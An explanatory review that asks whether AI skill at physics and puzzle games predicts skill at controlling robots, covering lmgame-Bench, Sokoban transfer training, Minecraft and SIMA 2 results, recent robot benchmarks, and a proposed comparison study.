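A model that learns to play a physics game well may not improve at other physical tasks, such as controlling a robot. This matters especially for Angry Birds, which researchers chose as a stand-in for acting in the physical world. Even within that game, the learning agents in Phy-Q did much worse on new level templates than on familiar ones.

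Researchers can look for a link between a game and another task in three ways. They can test many models on both and see whether the same models do well on both. They can train a model on one and see whether it improves at the other. Or they can put an agent into a world where it has never trained.

Correlation across models is the cheapest kind of evidence, but strong models tend to be good at most things. A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores are related once general ability is taken out:

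partial correlation = (r_GR − r_GA × r_RA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_RA²))

Suppose the correlation between game and robot scores (r_GR) is 0.7, and their correlations with a measure of general ability (r_GA and r_RA) are both 0.8. The partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is then (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17, so the game score would add very little to predictions of robot scores based on a general test.

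A gain on other physical tasks after training on games is better evidence of a shared skill, provided that the researchers also train a second copy of the model on something else. Without that comparison, the gain could come from practice with the answer format. A game-trained agent's success in an unfamiliar world is closest to what people want to know about robots, but it should also be compared with that of an agent that never trained on games.

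### Correlations in lmgame-Bench

lmgame-Bench, by Hu and colleagues, provides the first two kinds of evidence. It has six games: Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush, the courtroom story Ace Attorney and Super Mario Bros. Only Super Mario Bros. has much physics, since Mario builds up speed, jumps and falls. Tetris pieces drop one row at a time whatever their shape, and a box in Sokoban moves exactly one square per push.

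The harness accounts for a good deal of the models' performance. For the four grid games, its perception module reads the game's data and gives the model a list of positions, such as "Box at (2,3)". Its memory module keeps recent moves and adds lessons that o3 writes about earlier mistakes. In tests of 13 models from early 2025 and before, 40% of runs without the harness failed to beat random play, compared with 13% of runs with it. The harness makes it easier to tell models apart by their scores, but it also removes most of the test of visual perception, which a robot needs.

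Hu and colleagues compared eight models' game results with their results on 20 other tests. Sokoban scores correlated with mathematics and coding scores, and Ace Attorney scores with language scores. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros., the one game with real motion, because its results varied too much. With the harness, for example, GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 points over three runs with a standard deviation of 1,778, while random play averaged 987.

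The Sokoban result may only reflect which models reason at length before answering. Of the eight models tested with the harness, the five reasoning models all scored above zero and the other three scored zero. A test that ranked those five above the other three, but ordered the models within each group at random, would on average have a rank correlation of about 0.74 with these Sokoban scores. That is roughly the correlation needed for statistical significance with eight models.

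Hu and colleagues also tried to use a formula to predict each game's ranking of the models from their abilities in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The weight on physics was larger for Candy Crush, a game about matching sweets, than for any other game. The formula has six adjustable numbers for eight models, so it can fit a ranking closely even if its weights don't reflect the abilities behind that ranking. Even so, its predictions for Super Mario Bros. had a correlation of only 0.30 with the actual ranking.

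### What training on Sokoban improved

For the training experiment, Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that doesn't accept images. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy on a simplified Sokoban and another on a simplified Tetris. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same size of board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
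| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD, database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Training a model on Sokoban more than tripled its Blocksworld score when the puzzle was shown as a two-dimensional layout, but had no effect when it was described in words. Better planning should have raised both scores, so the model may instead have learned to read positions from a grid of symbols.

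WebShop, a simulated online shop, has no grid, so that explanation doesn't account for the gain there. But shopping takes several steps, and both copies had practiced acting over many turns in the games. Training a third copy on a many-turn task with no spatial content would show how much of the gain came from that practice.

Models that scored higher on Sokoban also tended to score higher on mathematics and coding, but training on Sokoban barely changed the mathematics score and lowered the coding score, which was measured on database queries. The mathematics score was already too high to rise much. Since the coding score had plenty of room to rise and fell instead, the correlation is poor evidence that Sokoban and coding draw on the same skill.

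None of this involved forces or collisions. The closest result for physics games is in *ICPRL*, where a VLM did better in Angry Birds after training on PHYRE and I-PHYRE, but that is still transfer between games.

### Training on moving scenes

*Learning to Reason in 4D* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) studied transfer in the opposite direction, from questions about videos to a game. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50,000 multiple-choice questions about 10,000 real videos. A question might ask how the distance between two people changes from the viewpoint of a third person who is also moving. Another copy of the model was trained on 800,000 questions about static scenes.

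They then trained these two copies and an unmodified one on the same recordings of people playing Minecraft, so that each could control a player. The tests were MineDojo tasks with moving targets: hunting or harvesting from cows, sheep, pigs and chickens, and fighting hostile creatures such as spiders and zombies.

| Earlier training | Animal tasks | Hostile-creature tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 10.2% |
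| Scenes without motion | 16.3% | 12.4% |
| Moving scenes | 26.5% | 22.3% |

The middle row makes this stronger evidence than the Sokoban experiment. Training on sixteen times as many questions about space made almost no difference, so extra training alone can't explain the gain of 11 or 12 percentage points. The gain also fits the finding from Atari games that models often misjudge how things are moving. If that weakness also limits them in Minecraft, training on motion should help in both.

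The copy trained on motion may have had another advantage. The full version of this model includes a component that takes three-dimensional information from a separate program, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the Minecraft player kept it. The researchers also chose only tasks with moving creatures, so the results don't show whether the benefit is specific to motion. The same training might have raised scores just as much for digging up stone.

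Following a cow requires the player to judge where it is going but not what would happen if something hit it. The experiment also doesn't show that a high Minecraft score predicts a good understanding of motion elsewhere. All three copies learned from recorded play, and a model could probably reach 26.5% by training on more of it.

### SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on

Google DeepMind built the agent SIMA 2 by training a small Gemini model first on recordings of people playing games and then with reinforcement learning. It trained in seven commercial games and three research environments. It takes the screen image as input and acts through a keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data.

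*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes tests in two games that the agent had not been trained to play. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, recently enough that Gemini's training data should contain little about it. The other was Minecraft, which Gemini's training data covers extensively, so only playing the game was new. The Minecraft test used 50 MineDojo tasks, each with 15 starting situations.

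SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both Minecraft and ASKA. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two types of task (collecting dirt and fighting a spider), while SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 types at least some of the time. People who had never played these games succeeded at their first attempt on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team warns against comparing people and the agent directly, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

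These results show that an agent can use some of its skills in a new game, but not how much of its success there comes from the games it trained on. SIMA 1 did not include a Gemini model, so SIMA 2's lead could come from Gemini's general knowledge, better game training, or both. Testing Gemini without game training in ASKA and Minecraft would help separate these explanations, but the SIMA Team tested it only in the ten training environments, where the small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%.

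The SIMA Team concludes from those low scores that models don't learn to act competently by training on text and images, and have to be taught to. That conclusion was reasonable in 2025, but general-purpose models have since become much better at acting. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra could find its way through large Minecraft buildings using keyboard-like commands.

Game training also lowered SIMA 2's scores by about 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test, relative to the Gemini model it came from. The SIMA Team calls the loss minor. Like the database query results in lmgame-Bench, it suggests that getting better at games doesn't make a model better at everything.

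The team also tried SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds generated by another Google model, Genie 3, where it could walk to places it was told to find. They judged its performance by watching and published no success rate. Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the agent's skills as building blocks for robots, but lists precise low-level actions, which robots constantly need, among the unsolved problems. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, was open-minded about using SIMA 2 in robotics but called the real world both harder and easier than video games.

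### Language models in control of robots

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) tested models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each of the ten tasks in ten new scenes.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Forty of Astra's successes came from four tasks it never failed: playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only 5 of 90 attempts across all models ended with a dish in the dishwasher rack.

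The study contains no game scores, so it can't show that such scores predict anything about robots. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in both the study and the Minecraft test KradleBench, but a model that leads many kinds of test would probably lead both even if they had no physical skill in common. Most of the physics-puzzle results come from much older models, and none of the models tested in DeepPHY is among the leaders in this study.

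GPT-6 Astra's clear lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in games did not carry over to RoboColiseum, a simulated robot test. Astra did better at predicting chain reactions in DominoBench, navigating in Mine Odyssey and solving mazes. But in October 2026 the two almost tied in RoboColiseum, with 75.99% for Astra and 76.28% for Opus, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Opus was also the best of the four language models at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, though a program built for robots beat all four. Two models are too few to establish or rule out a correlation between game scores and performance on robot tasks.

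Even two robot tests from the same organisation can rank models differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 78 points on the organisation's test with physical robot arms, one behind Astra and three ahead of Fable 5.2. On its test with a simulated humanoid, Sol scored 17 points below Astra and also trailed Fable. If results on one robot test are an uncertain guide to results on another, scores in a slingshot game are unlikely to predict robot performance precisely.

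Robot scores, like game scores, depend on the harness, the software between the model and what it controls. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that other researchers had already trained. Comparing game and robot scores could therefore partly measure how similar the two harnesses are.

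### The study that is missing

No published study seems to have compared the same models' scores on physics puzzles with their results on robots. Such a comparison could use Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF in which real two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, with 30 trials each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the tasks include tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl and pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. Both could be levels in PHYRE or The Incredible Machine. Other tasks, such as finding a hidden marker pen, depend more on memory and perception.

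That mixture of tasks allows a more specific test than one overall correlation. If PHYRE measures physical reasoning, its scores should predict success with the tray and the towel better than they predict success at finding the pen. They should also predict the tray and towel results better than Sokoban scores do. If PHYRE and Sokoban scores predict all the robot tasks equally well, general ability more likely explains the correlation.

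The study would need at least 20 models, preferably from many developers, because successive versions from one company are not independent. With 20 independent models, a rank correlation of about 0.45 would be statistically significant. Thirty trials of a single task would measure a 50% success rate only to within about 18 percentage points, so the researchers should pool several physical tasks.

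Researchers comparing game scores with robot scores should also run both tests on the same model versions at about the same time. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by a company that evaluates robots, found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, and then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds of success within three months. On Ember-0, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Pairing one version's game score with the next version's robot score could create a correlation or hide one.

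A training experiment could test directly for a shared skill. One copy of an open model would practise physics puzzles, and another would practise Sokoban or Tetris for the same length of time, with the same kind of images and commands. Both would then control the same robot without any robot training. If the first copy did better with the tray and the towel but no better at finding the pen, it would have learned something about physics that is useful outside the game.
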